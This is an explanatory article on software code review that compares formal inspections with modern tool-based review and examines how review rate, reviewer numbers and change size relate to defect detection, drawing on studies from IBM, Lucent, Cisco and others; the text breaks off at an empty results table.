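# Review speed, reviewer load and defect detection in software code review

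## What code review is and how its success is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is merged, or added to the shared code base. A change is the set of edits that an author submits for one review. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, it is called a pull request. Teams review code mainly to catch defects, but also to keep it readable and make sure more than one person knows how it works. IBM formalised the practice in the 1970s, and most organisations have since adopted something much lighter. Judging whether either kind of review works takes some care, because "fast" has two meanings in this field and a review can look good by one measure and poor by another.

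### Inspection

At IBM in the 1970s, a programmer who had finished 400 lines of code to tidy up customer names would have sent them to an inspection, a formal review with assigned roles, individual preparation, a meeting and a record of the defects. The standard account, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), describes a team of about four people, made up of a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. The moderator runs the inspection, and ideally has special training and comes from an unrelated project.

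Once the code compiles cleanly, each team member studies it alone, using a checklist of common errors and a ranking of the error types found in recent inspections. The team then meets, and one member, usually the coder, explains the logic, covering every branch at least once, while the others ask questions. When a question exposes an error, the moderator records it with its type and severity, and the team moves on without looking for a solution. In one of Fagan's sample records, which could pass for a review comment written today, the coder has used the wrong variable in a routine that counts the leading spaces in a name.

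The moderator issues a written report within a day, the coder repairs the errors, and the moderator checks that every item in the report is resolved. If the repairs touch more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Fagan put the whole procedure at 90 to 100 person-hours for four people working on systems software, and much less for application programs. He still thought it a saving, because he estimated that errors cost 10 to 100 times as much to repair late in development as early on.

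### Modern code review

Today the same lines would more likely go through modern code review, which Bacchelli and Bird defined in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) as review that is informal, uses a software tool and happens regularly. At Microsoft, where they did the study, the code's author groups the changed files in a tool called CodeFlow, writes a description, picks reviewers and submits the change. CodeFlow emails the reviewers, who each open the change when they choose, see the edited lines highlighted and comment on particular lines. The author replies or uploads a new version, and this continues until everyone is satisfied or the author drops the change. At Google, the process normally needs only one reviewer, according to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018).

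What counts as approval varies. For *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) watched ten developers at a company whose tool, Gerrit, takes votes from −2 to +2 and blocks a merge until the votes add up to at least +2. The developers often voted for a change while still asking for corrections, and trusted the author to make them without a second review, whereas an inspection moderator would have checked the corrections. Sadowski and colleagues note that CodeFlow lets authors merge without any approval.

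The time that inspections took and the difficulty of scheduling their meetings did much to move industry from formal inspections to reviews without meetings. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, report that developers and organisations complained about both problems, and that tight deadlines made inspections easy to skip. They cite measurements published by Votta in 1993, which found that 20 percent of an inspection's calendar time was lost to scheduling. Later findings also weakened the case for holding a meeting. Fagan believed that the team found most errors together and far fewer while preparing alone, but Tian (2007), in *Software Quality Engineering*, a textbook author's teaching slides, lists the later finding that preparation detects most defects and the meeting consolidates them. A team that accepts this can drop the meeting and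 let people read whenever they have time, as open-source projects were already doing by mailing list.

In *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices*, Rigby and Bird compared projects at Google, Microsoft and the chip maker AMD with older inspection data. Cipriani (2021), in the developer's blog post *Code Review is Work*, reports their result as about ten days for an inspection and about one day for a modern review. The projects differ in more than their review procedure, so the lighter modern procedure may not explain the whole difference. Both figures are calendar times and don't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

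### Two meanings of "fast"

A review can be fast because the reviewer gets through many lines an hour (a high review rate) or because the author waits only briefly for an answer (a short turnaround time). Suppose an author requests review of a 60-line change at ten on Monday morning, and the reviewer opens it at ten on Wednesday morning and approves it two minutes later. The turnaround time is 48 hours and two minutes, and the review rate is 1,800 lines an hour. A colleague who opened the change at once and studied it for 40 minutes would have read only 90 lines an hour, but the author would have had an answer almost two days sooner.

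Of the 34 reviews that Heander and colleagues observed, five took one or two minutes, and all five ended in a vote in favour. The mean was 19 minutes and the longest took 75. A minute may be enough for a trivial edit, but turnaround statistics don't show whether a review was short because the edit was trivial or because the reviewer read carelessly. The same paper cites a median of under four hours from submission to acceptance at Google. If most of that time is waiting, the median would hardly change even if every reviewer there read twice as fast.

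### The measures, with a worked example

Six measures recur in research on review.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Review rate | lines read ÷ hours of active reading |
| Turnaround time | time of response or approval − time of request |
| Yield | defects found ÷ defects present before the review × 100 |
| Defect density | defects found ÷ lines reviewed × 1,000 |
| Reviewer load | changes, lines or open requests per person in a period |
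| Review coverage | changes that someone other than the author reviewed ÷ all changes × 100 |

Fagan calls yield "error detection efficiency", and Rigby and colleagues call turnaround time the "review interval". Turnaround figures are comparable only if they measure time to the same event, either the first response or the approval, which may come several rounds later.

Suppose the 400 lines contain 10 defects (all numbers in this example are invented). Anna reads the change in one hour and finds six of the defects, while Ben reads it in 15 minutes and finds two. Both open it three hours after the request and respond as soon as they finish. To calculate each reviewer's load and coverage, suppose also that the team merges 25 such changes a week and that its only reviewer, either Anna or Ben, has five hours a week for reviewing.

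| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate | 400 ÷ 1 = 400 lines an hour | 400 ÷ 0.25 = 1,600 lines an hour |
| Turnaround time | 3 h + 1 h = 4 h | 3 h + 15 min = 3 h 15 min |
| Yield | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |
| Defect density | 6 ÷ 400 × 1,000 = 15 per thousand lines | 2 ÷ 400 × 1,000 = 5 per thousand lines |
| Reviewer load | 5 changes (2,000 lines) a week | 20 changes (8,000 lines) a week |
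| Review coverage | 5 ÷ 25 = 20% | 20 ÷ 25 = 80% |

Ben reads four times as fast as Anna, but the author gets an answer less than a fifth sooner. His coverage is far better. He also finds more defects per hour, eight against her six, so a manager who tracked only that number would prefer him, although he leaves eight of the ten defects in every change he approves. If he found one defect per change instead of two, his hourly count would drop to four and Anna would lead on that measure as well. Experiments have to establish which case is closer to real reviewers, and the recommended review rates depend on the answer.

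Defect density is the easiest of these numbers to misread, because it depends on the code as much as on the reviewer. If Anna reviews a cleaner change of 400 lines with only two defects and finds both, her yield is 100 percent, but her density is 5 per thousand lines, the same as Ben's on the first change. Fagan ranked program modules by density to identify the error-prone ones, with densities in his example ranging from 31 errors per thousand lines down to 15. He did so on the condition that the yield of the inspections was fairly constant. Otherwise, a low density could equally mean a hurried inspection.

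Coverage is also hard to measure, because researchers must decide what counts as a review. Some open-source projects, including Apache, let a core developer post a change and treat silence after a set period as approval. Studies of review also tend to include only reviewed changes. Rigby and colleagues left out contributions that drew no response, and Sadowski and colleagues left out changes without a reviewer. These exclusions make sense for studying how reviews proceed, but researchers cannot compute coverage from the changes that remain.

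### Why few teams know their yield

Yield is calculated by dividing by the number of defects present in the code, which is known only in experiments. Experimenters can plant known errors or use code whose defects earlier work has established. A working team can only wait and count the defects that surface later.

Fagan measured the share of errors caught by inspection in a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements, unit testing found another 8, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. He gives the yield as 82 percent. The denominator includes only errors that were found, so the true yield would be lower if others remained undetected after six months. The figure also comes from a single program written by two programmers.

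Most teams do not keep even these records, so researchers use substitutes. The most convenient is the review comment, which the tool already stores. Developers in the open-source projects that Rigby and colleagues studied did not record defects, so the researchers counted "issues" raised in discussion. They acknowledge that an issue may be a question or a reviewer's own misunderstanding. A count of zero is even harder to interpret, because the code may have been clean or the change may not have been read.

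Other substitutes are based on the defects that review missed. A researcher can trace a later bug fix back to the change that introduced the faulty lines, or count reverts, which are merged changes that a team later undoes. Both methods can reveal harm that review comments don't show. But a bug gets fixed only if somebody finds it, which is more likely in heavily used code, and teams also revert changes for reasons other than defects. To calculate the percentage of defects caught from either count, a researcher would also need to know how many the review caught.

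### What reviews find

Even a complete count of defects depends on what its author means by a defect. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, distinguish three definitions in the research literature. The narrowest includes only findings that make the program fail. A wider one includes any incorrect code, even if it doesn't cause a failure. The widest includes any departure from quality, even a badly chosen name. The same researcher may use different definitions in different papers. A density of 15 defects per thousand lines under the widest definition might be 3 under the narrowest.

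Mäntylä and Lassenius used the widest definition of a defect, counting anything the review team judged to be a departure from quality. Mäntylä observed and recorded nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering design software, and the two researchers also collected the defect logs of 23 reviews by student groups. They gathered 388 defects from industry and 371 from the students. About 75 percent did not affect the visible function of the software but made it harder to understand or modify. Mäntylä and Lassenius call these evolvability defects. With false alarms removed, the share was 77 percent in industry and 85 percent among the students. More than half of the industrial evolvability defects concerned the structure of the code, such as duplicated logic or a function in the wrong module, and about a third concerned names, comments and other documentation. Only about a tenth concerned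 layout, which a formatting program can mostly fix.

In both settings, the programmers had tested their code before review, so the tests had presumably already removed many functional defects. Untested code would give a different mix. The industrial reviews all came from one company, and some reviewers there admitted that they had not prepared properly. Still, Siy and Votta had found a similar mix in an earlier study at another company, with 60 percent evolvability defects, 18 percent functional defects and 22 percent false alarms.

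These are shares of the defects that reviewers found, and the shares among all defects in the code may differ. Suppose four of the ten defects in the invented change affect function, and Anna's six finds include just one of them. Her yield is still 60 percent overall, but it is 25 percent for the defects that would make the program misbehave, which is the figure needed by someone who relies on review to prevent failures.

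Bacchelli and Bird found a similar pattern at Microsoft. Of the 873 programmers who answered their survey, 44 percent named finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. But of the 570 review comments the researchers classified, 29 percent proposed improvements to working code and only 14 percent concerned defects, most of them small logic errors. The sample came from threads with at least two comments, so it missed any defect that an author fixed without replying. Interviews still supported the general pattern, as developers complained of reviewers who commented on formatting and overlooked security problems.

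Their explanation is that reviewers often do not understand the change well enough. Interviewees described understanding as the main difficulty of reviewing, and one tester said it took most of the time. In the survey, programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review, and much more than improving the code. About 91 percent said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82 percent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. A reviewer new to the code can spot a bad name, but must know about an assumption made three files away to notice that a new function breaks it.

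One respondent pointed out that reviewing a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading much more code than the change contains. A review rate computed from the changed lines leaves out that reading, so two reviewers with the same rate of 400 lines an hour may have done very different amounts of work.

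## Choosing how fast to read

The usual advice is to read code at about 100 lines an hour and no faster than 200. A reviewer who followed it would spend two to four hours on the 400-line change that Anna read in one hour and Ben in 15 minutes. The best data link slower reading to higher yield, but they don't establish a speed at which yield suddenly drops. Part of the link may also exist only because finding more defects makes a review take longer.

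### Where the advice comes from

Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, lists the usual rules for inspections. Each inspector should prepare at about 100 lines of code an hour, and at most 200. The team should then go through the code in its meeting at about 125 lines an hour, and at most 250. Of these, the preparation rates carry over to modern code review, because a reviewer working alone in a tool does roughly what an inspector did before the meeting.

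Fagan's original IBM paper gives similar numbers, 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. But he offered them for scheduling and did not compare teams that read at different speeds. He called them conservative, applied them only to systems programming, and expected each project to replace them with figures from its own history. IBM repeated this caution a year later in its manual *Inspections in Application Development* (1977), which told each installation to adapt the time estimates to its own conditions.

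In a case from Fagan's paper, inspectors at Aetna prepared for the code inspection at 709 lines an hour and covered 539 lines an hour in the meeting. Their preparation rate was more than three times today's recommended maximum, yet the program's design and code inspections had a combined yield of 82 percent. This is only one program, and business code in COBOL may be easier to follow than operating system code. Still, the case is a reason to doubt that one limit suits all code.

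Writers usually cite three later industrial studies alongside Fagan's in support of slow reading. In a 1981 technical report from IBM's site in Kingston, New York, Buck recommended that reviewers spend at least a set amount of time on preparation and in the meeting, so as to find more defects. His data came from an experiment in which teams of three, four and five people did equally well. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes that experiment as uncontrolled. Weller's 1993 field study covered teams of three to four reviewers. According to Paulk, it found that preparation rate and familiarity with the product mattered most to how well an inspection worked, and that the amount of material per meeting also mattered for designs.

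Russell published the third study in 1991, on inspections in very large developments. In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) had trouble comparing their results with Russell's and Weller's, because such studies often publish summary statistics without the number of defects found. Russell and Weller both drew on working projects, where nobody assigns a reading speed and reviewers slow down or speed up for reasons connected with the code.

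*A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), a Bell Labs paper, models how the effort spent per thousand lines relates to the effectiveness of the inspection, using data from several hundred code inspections and from later testing. Because testing finds some of the defects that inspectors missed, this approach comes closer to measuring yield than a count of inspection findings does. Bell Labs used the model to set recommended preparation times and inspection rates.

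Some of the agreement on slow reading may reflect habit. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes code reading, a technique in which inspectors typically read 1,000 lines a day. Over an eight-hour day that is 125 lines an hour, the same as Fagan's preparation rate, but the figure describes usual practice and doesn't show how fast inspectors can read without missing defects. The review also concludes that studies of inspection often overstate its benefits and understate its costs.

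### Yield at 200 lines an hour

The most direct analysis of reading speed is Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009). Their data come from courses in the Personal Software Process, a method that teaches developers to measure and control their own work. Each student writes up to ten small programs and records the size of each, the time spent and every defect. Reviews begin with the seventh program, and the exercises from then on include sorting a linked list and calculating a multiple regression.

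The student reviews alone, checking the design before writing code and the code before compiling it (translating it into a form the computer can run). For each defect, the student records the stage that introduced it and the stage that removed it. The student can use these records to estimate yield because compiling and testing expose defects that the review missed. If 12 logged defects were present at the start of a code review, and the student removed seven in the review, four while compiling and one in testing, the yield was 7 ÷ 12, or 58 percent. As at Aetna, the count leaves out defects that nobody found.

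Kemerer and Paulk analysed two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs. They used regression to estimate how yield changes with review rate when other measured factors are held constant. They also used mixed models to account for the tendency of programs by the same developer to be similar. Without that adjustment, one careful student who reviewed four programs slowly would count as four independent pieces of evidence for slow reading.

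Review rate remained a significant factor after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for the developer's ability and other significant features of the process. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half of those in code reviews. Controlling for ability matters because able developers might both write cleaner programs and review them more patiently. Ability also has to be measured directly, rather than through years of experience, a common stand-in. In his earlier dissertation, which relied mostly on data from the same courses, Paulk found that ability had a significant effect on software quality but years of experience did not.

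These results do not show a threshold at 200 lines an hour. Kemerer and Paulk took the figure from existing advice, rather than searching for the speed at which yield collapses, and found that reviews within it were effective. A significant effect of rate in a regression means that yield tends to fall as rate rises, which fits a gradual decline. A reviewer at 220 lines an hour has no reason to expect a much worse result than one at 190. Most managers need to know how much a team would lose at 400 lines an hour, and they cannot work that out from the yields at or below 200.

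The yields may not carry over to reviews of a colleague's code. A student who reviews code before compiling it can raise the count of defects found by catching misspelt names and missing brackets that the compiler would have caught. In modern code review, the change has usually compiled and often passed tests, so the remaining defects are likely to be harder to see. The student also knows what the program is meant to do, which saves time, but the misunderstanding that caused an error can also hide it from the student.

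Developers can review their own work without waiting for anyone else to be available. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a later analysis of data from these courses, reports that the design review found 53 percent of design defects and recommends that all developers review their own work. Doing so before requesting a review leaves fewer defects for a colleague to spend time on.

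### Finding defects also slows the review

Suppose a reviewer always reads at 300 lines an hour and needs five minutes to confirm and write up each defect. She finds two defects in one 300-line change and ten in another.

| | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Defects found | 2 | 10 |
| Time to confirm and record them | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
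| Total time | 70 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Measured review rate | 257 lines an hour | 164 lines an hour |

The reviewer read both changes at the same speed, and she might not have found any more defects in the first if she had been told to slow down. An analyst who plotted these two reviews would still conclude that slow reading finds five times as many defects.

In a footnote in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) raise this objection to Buck's recommendation of a minimum time. In 233 individual preparations at the telephone equipment maker Lucent, they found a correlation of only 0.26 between preparation time and defects found, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For meetings, the correlation between duration and new defects was 0.57. The stronger link is unsurprising, since each new defect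 in a meeting can start a discussion. Porter and colleagues could not tell how much of the time was effort and how much was a result of the defects, so they left both durations out of their statistical model.

Kemerer and Paulk's controls deal with some of the problem. Using yield instead of a raw count keeps a review from looking successful just because the program had many defects, and adjusting for ability helps to separate the effect of reading slowly from the effect of being a careful developer. But if a developer happens to notice more of the defects in one program than in another, the extra finds still lengthen that review. Students in these courses record how long each defect took to fix, so an analyst could subtract fixing time where it fell within the review, but the remaining time would still include time spent deciding whether a suspicious line was wrong.

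Studies that compare defect density with review rate have a further weakness, because both measures depend on the number of lines. Suppose a reviewer studies 200 new lines for 30 minutes and finds four defects. Her rate is 400 lines an hour and the density is 20 defects per thousand lines. If the author had also moved 800 unchanged lines to another file and she had sensibly skipped them, the review tool would have reported 2,000 lines an hour and a density of 4. Laitenberger and colleagues caution that earlier work at AT&T used size on both sides of the equation in this way. The same caution applies to the well-known result from Cisco, quoted by Conley, that density was below average in 87 percent of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour.

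Bias can also make slow review look less effective than it is. Reviewers slow down for difficult code, where defects are probably harder to find, so slow reviews might show a low yield even if slowing down helped. Readers therefore can't safely correct the published figures by assuming that they all exaggerate the benefit.

An experiment can avoid these problems by fixing the reading time in advance. An experimenter could give 40 reviewers the same 400 lines of code, planted with known errors called seeded defects, and toss a coin to decide whether each reviewer gets one hour (400 lines an hour) or two hours and 40 minutes (150 lines an hour). The defects a reviewer finds then cannot affect the time assigned, and both groups read equally difficult code. The experimenter would have to compare the groups by assigned time, even if some reviewers finished early. Otherwise, reviewers who stopped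 early because they found little would count as faster readers, and the number of defects found would again affect the measured speed.

A working team could run a slower version by randomly assigning comparable changes to two reading rates and counting the defects that surface later. An easier improvement is to have reviewers mark suspicious lines with a keystroke and write their comments afterwards, so that the team can time reading and commenting separately. This removes most of the recording time from the measured reading rate but doesn't correct for differences in code difficulty.

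### Adding reviewers instead of hours

Porter and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on working inspections, but they varied the number of reviewers and did not set how fast they read. For 18 months from June 1994, they assigned the inspections on a Lucent project that was building a compiler for telephone-switch software, with more than 55,000 new lines of C++ code. Whenever a piece of code was ready, typically about 300 lines, they randomly chose whether it would be inspected by one, two or four reviewers and by one team or two. With two teams, they also varied whether the author had to fix the problems the first team found before the second team started. They then drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. One of the researchers attended 125 of the 130 meetings to check the records.

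Porter and colleagues studied 88 inspections and concluded that none of these arrangements had a significant overall effect on defect detection. Teams of four reviewers found no more defects than teams of two, although they used significantly more person-hours. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs, or a pair into two people working separately, didn't help either. Requiring repairs between the inspections by two pairs doubled the median wait before the last meeting, from about 10 working days to 20, although only four inspections took that form.

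In the detailed results, single reviewers did worse than teams of two or four, and the researchers dropped solo inspections after seven inspections. This exception matters for modern code review, where one reviewer is often the norm, but chance may explain it. In the follow-up analysis, the presence of either of two particular reviewers made a clear difference to the number of defects found, and one of them had never been assigned a solo inspection. Team size had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for the reviewers and the code.

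In that follow-up, Porter and colleagues tried to explain why results varied so widely between inspections that followed the same procedure. Their model used the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to and the presence of particular reviewers, and it accounted for about half of the variation in defects found. By their figures, team size, number of teams and repair policy together accounted for only about 2 percent. Each programmer worked on particular parts of the compiler, and the parts were written at different stages of the project, so they could not separate the effect of the programmer from that of the part or the date.

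The experiment is weak evidence against slow reading, because the reviewers were already reading slowly. Lucent had a limit of 300 lines in at most two hours, and the teams generally kept to it. The experiment did not compare 150 lines an hour with 1,000. The researchers also had to measure success by defect density, because they couldn't calculate yield. The results do challenge the idea that any extra hour of review finds more defects. Adding a second pair of readers increased the hours spent but not the number of defects found, and who the readers were mattered more than how many there were.

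### Preparation effort and size

Laitenberger and colleagues examined the time reviewers spend preparing at another Lucent site, in Nuremberg, where teams built optical networking equipment. They had records of 340 reviews, of which 145 covered specifications, 94 designs and 101 code. In their model, larger material contains more defects to find and leads reviewers to spend more time preparing, and more preparation leads to more defects found.

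They used path analysis, a set of linked regressions, to estimate the strength of each relationship. A coefficient of 0.5 means that when one factor rises by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual spread), the other rises by half a standard deviation, with the remaining factor held constant.

| Reviews | Size → preparation effort | Preparation effort → defects found | Size → defects found |
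|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Designs | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Code | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.13 (not significant) |

For all three kinds of review, preparation effort predicted the number of defects found better than the size of the material did. Reviewers also read larger material faster. Effort was measured as the team's total hours, which can rise simply because more people take part, but the relationship held when Laitenberger and colleagues used effort per reviewer instead.

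They also report a ceiling effect, in which further hours bring smaller and smaller gains. Their equation has the form *defects = a × effort^b*, with *b* between 0 and 1. If *b* were 0.5, doubling the preparation time would raise the number of defects found by 41 percent. Doubling it again would raise the new total by another 41 percent but take twice as much extra time. The curve is gradual and has no threshold, but the researchers chose this form because they expected diminishing returns, so a good fit doesn't rule out a sharper bend somewhere.

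The paper uses a simple calculation to explain why adding people should also bring diminishing returns. If each reviewer independently has a 40 percent chance of noticing a given defect, then *k* reviewers miss it with probability 0.6^*k*. One reviewer would catch 40 percent of such defects, two would catch 64 percent and four would catch 87 percent. Four reviewers should therefore find about a third more than two, but the experiment at the other Lucent site found no such gain. The researchers suspected that people in larger meetings dismissed more of the issues found beforehand, some of which may have been real defects.

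The objection about reverse causation also applies to the Nuremberg model. Laitenberger and colleagues quote Porter and colleagues' call to study both how preparation affects defects and how defects affect preparation, but their own model has an arrow only from preparation to defects. The estimates would look much the same if part of the influence ran the other way. The team logged defects in the meeting, so preparation time probably included less paperwork than if reviewers had written everything up alone, but it still included time spent confirming that defects were real.

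The records also give an idea of how fast people read when nobody enforces a limit. The median code review covered 1,450 lines, most reviews had three reviewers, and the reviewers usually spent two to eight hours in total on preparation. If all three read everything, each read about 540 to 2,200 lines an hour. They found an average of 7 defects per thousand lines, including minor ones. The slower readers in the Lucent experiment found a median of 12, even though that count included only defects that affected how the program worked. Differences in the code could account for the whole gap, so the comparison is only a hint that slower reading helps.

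### A procedure for choosing a rate

No study establishes a single correct speed, so a team has to choose one based on the consequences of a missed defect and the difficulty of the code. The rates below are starting points. The range of 100 to 150 follows Fagan's schedule and the usual inspection rules, and 200 is the limit that Kemerer and Paulk examined. The figure of 400 is a judgement, supported by little except the Aetna team's good results at higher speeds.

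| | Simple code that the reviewer knows | Intricate or unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| A defect would be noticed quickly and easy to undo | up to 400 lines an hour | up to 200 |
| A defect would be costly or might go unnoticed | up to 200 | 100 to 150 |

1. Ask what would happen if the change were wrong. A misaligned button on an internal page belongs in the top row. A change to billing or access control belongs in the bottom row, even if it is short.
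2. Judge the difficulty for the person who will do the reading. Familiarity was one of the two factors that mattered most in Weller's study, so if a colleague knows the code, changing the reviewer may achieve more than slowing down.
3. Divide the number of changed lines by the rate and reserve that much time. Leave out generated files and blocks that the author merely moved, after checking that they really are unchanged, and allow extra time for code outside the change that the reviewer must read to understand it.
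4. Record active reading time for a few weeks, if possible without the time spent writing comments. Paulk found that teams could hold reviews consistently and still exceed the recommended rates, so a written limit is no proof of the actual speed.
5. Look into the reviews that were unusually fast. Bull HN Information Systems (1999) plotted the preparation rate of each code inspection against an upper control limit, a line that marks a rate as out of the ordinary. A fast review may have a good explanation, such as the same renaming repeated across 50 files. If it doesn't, a second reading is cheap.
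6. Adjust the rates with the team's own results, using seeded defects or the defects that surface after merging. If reviews at 200 lines an hour miss no more than reviews of similar code at 100, the team can stop paying for the slower ones.

The rate is an upper limit. A reviewer who has understood a simple change in ten minutes gains nothing by spending another twenty on it.

### What 1,000 lines cost

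| Review rate | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 150 lines an hour | 6 h 40 min | 13 h 20 min |
| 400 lines an hour | 2 h 30 min | 5 h |
| 1,000 lines an hour | 1 h | 2 h |

These figures cover reading only. In the Lucent experiment, the median inspection took 22 person-hours per thousand lines, including the meeting and the author's time in it.

For one reviewer reading 1,000 lines, slowing from 1,000 to 400 lines an hour takes an extra hour and a half, and slowing from 400 to 150 takes another four hours and ten minutes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many more defects the reviewer finds and how much later work each one saves. Suppose the 1,000 lines contain 12 defects, and a missed defect takes five hours longer to deal with than one found in review. Slowing from 400 to 150 then has to catch 4.17 ÷ 5, or 0.83, additional defects to save as much time as it takes,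 which is a rise in yield of about 7 percentage points. The same calculation gives the following results for other values of the extra time per missed defect.

| Extra cost of a missed defect | Rise in yield needed, 1,000 → 400 lines an hour | Rise in yield needed, 400 → 150 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25 points | 69 points |
| 5 hours | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| 50 hours | 0.25 points | 0.7 points |

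Reading at 150 lines an hour is almost certainly a waste for defects that take half an hour to fix later. For defects that take a week or more of work to fix, even a small improvement in yield would justify reading that slowly, so a team can reasonably do so without waiting for a better experiment. The choice is hardest for defects in the middle row, where it depends on whether slowing from 400 to 150 lines an hour raises yield by more than 7 points.

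## Choosing how much to review at once and for how long

Reading a 1,000-line change at 150 lines an hour takes six hours and 40 minutes, which few people would attempt in one sitting. The best-known advice is to review 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. All three limits became well known through a study at Cisco that ended in 2006. A later experiment supports the general idea that reviewers find a larger share of the defects in small changes, but it doesn't support the exact numbers. There is very little direct evidence that reviewers get sharply worse after an hour.

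### The Cisco study

Smart Bear, which sold the review tool Code Collaborator, ran the study with the Cisco team behind MeetingPlace, a teleconferencing product. Smart Bear's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published on AgileConnection, reports that 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code over 10 months. Cisco's version control system rejected unreviewed changes. Code Collaborator recorded the size of each review, the hours people spent on it and the defects they logged.

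The logged defects were unreliable. According to Conley's blog post on the study, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, the analysts picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects by reading the discussions. They defined a defect as any code change that would not have happened without the review, so rewording a comment counted the same as fixing a crash. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines. They found no defects in 61 percent of the reviews, and between 10 and 130 per thousand lines in the rest.

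In this sample, defect density was usually below average when reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour. Reviewers who read slower than 400 lines an hour had above-average densities. Density was also high in reviews of under 200 lines, often several times the average. Smart Bear concluded from these patterns that 200 lines is a good limit for one review and 400 is the absolute maximum.

Smart Bear had an obvious interest in the result and published the full study in its own book. It also claimed that reviewers using its tool found defects seven times as fast as reviewers in four older studies of formal inspection. Nobody at Cisco formally inspected the same code for comparison, and counting every edit as a defect will produce a high number of defects per hour.

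### A mean of 1,280 lines

The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, a mean of 1,280 lines each, which is more than three times the recommended maximum. Most reviews may still have been small, because a few very large ones can raise the mean. If 90 percent of the reviews had covered 200 lines each, the remaining 250 would have averaged 11,000. No one reads 11,000 lines closely for a single approval, so these reviews would probably have been of imported libraries, generated files or code that had only been moved.

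The way Smart Bear counted lines may also have inflated the total. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that a density should include all the lines in a file, including comments and blank lines. If the 3.2 million includes unchanged lines in edited files, reviewers needed to read far fewer. Either way, the mean is a poor guide to a typical review. The median and the number of reviews in each size range would have been more useful, since the low densities for large reviews could come from a small group of unusual ones.

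### Why density falls as size rises

Suppose a reviewer finds exactly two defects in every change, however long it is.

| Lines reviewed | Defects found | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 20 |
| 200 | 2 | 10 |
| 400 | 2 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |

If a reviewer finds the same number of defects in ten times as many lines, defect density falls by nine-tenths, because density is the number of defects divided by the number of lines. Plotting density against the number of lines therefore tends to produce a downward slope even when size has no effect on the number of defects found. If an analyst shuffled the defect counts at random among the 300 Cisco reviews, removing any link with size, the chart would still slope downwards.

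Whether the reviewer's yield is falling too depends on how many defects the extra lines contain, which the chart can't show.

Very small reviews exaggerate the pattern. One defect in a 20-line change is a density of 50 per thousand lines, and a 1,000-line review would need 50 defects to match it. The Cisco average seems to weight every review equally, whatever its size. If the 39 percent of reviews with defects were spread evenly between 10 and 130 defects per thousand lines, their mean would be 70. Counting the remaining reviews as zero brings the overall average to about 27, close to the reported 32.

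The 450-line speed limit has a similar problem. Density equals defects per hour divided by lines per hour, and Conley reports that the study treated defects per hour as roughly constant, at about 15. At that rate, a reviewer's density would drop below the average of 32 defects per thousand lines at 469 lines an hour, because 15 ÷ 469 is 0.032. A constant hourly count would therefore produce about the same limit. Yield would still fall with speed, since a reviewer would find 15 defects in an hour whether they read 469 lines or 1,000. But it would fall gradually, and 450 would be roughly the speed at which a reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour has average density.

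Even the claim that reviewers find a constant number of defects per hour is doubtful. The evidence for it is that reviewers found fewer than 20 defects an hour in 94 percent of reviews, but they found none in most of those.

### What survives from Cisco

The evidence still supports the advice not to read too fast, mainly because Kemerer and Paulk also found that faster reviews tended to have lower yield. The limits of 200 and 400 lines may be sensible in practice, but they aren't measured boundaries and have to be justified on other grounds.

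Review rates at Cisco varied widely, even when different people read the same code, and the size of a change did not predict how fast someone would read it. A manager therefore can't tell from the size of a change how carefully a colleague has read it. This finding doesn't depend on defect density.

The study's advice to authors is harder to judge. In about 15 percent of reviews, the author added explanatory notes before the reviewer started, and defect density in those reviews never exceeded 30. The authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have made reviewers less critical. Smart Bear examined 300 of the annotated reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and asking about other parts of the code, and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes. Conley was inclined to believe that the notes had made reviewers less critical. Careful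 authors may also both write notes and make fewer errors, in which case requiring notes from everyone would achieve less than the chart suggests.

### An experiment with small and large changes

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) provides better evidence on size because it measured yield directly, using seeded defects. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, each reviewed three changes to a text editor whose code they had never worked on. They reviewed the small change first, then the two large ones in random order. The yields and review rates below are calculated from the mean defect counts and times.

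| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
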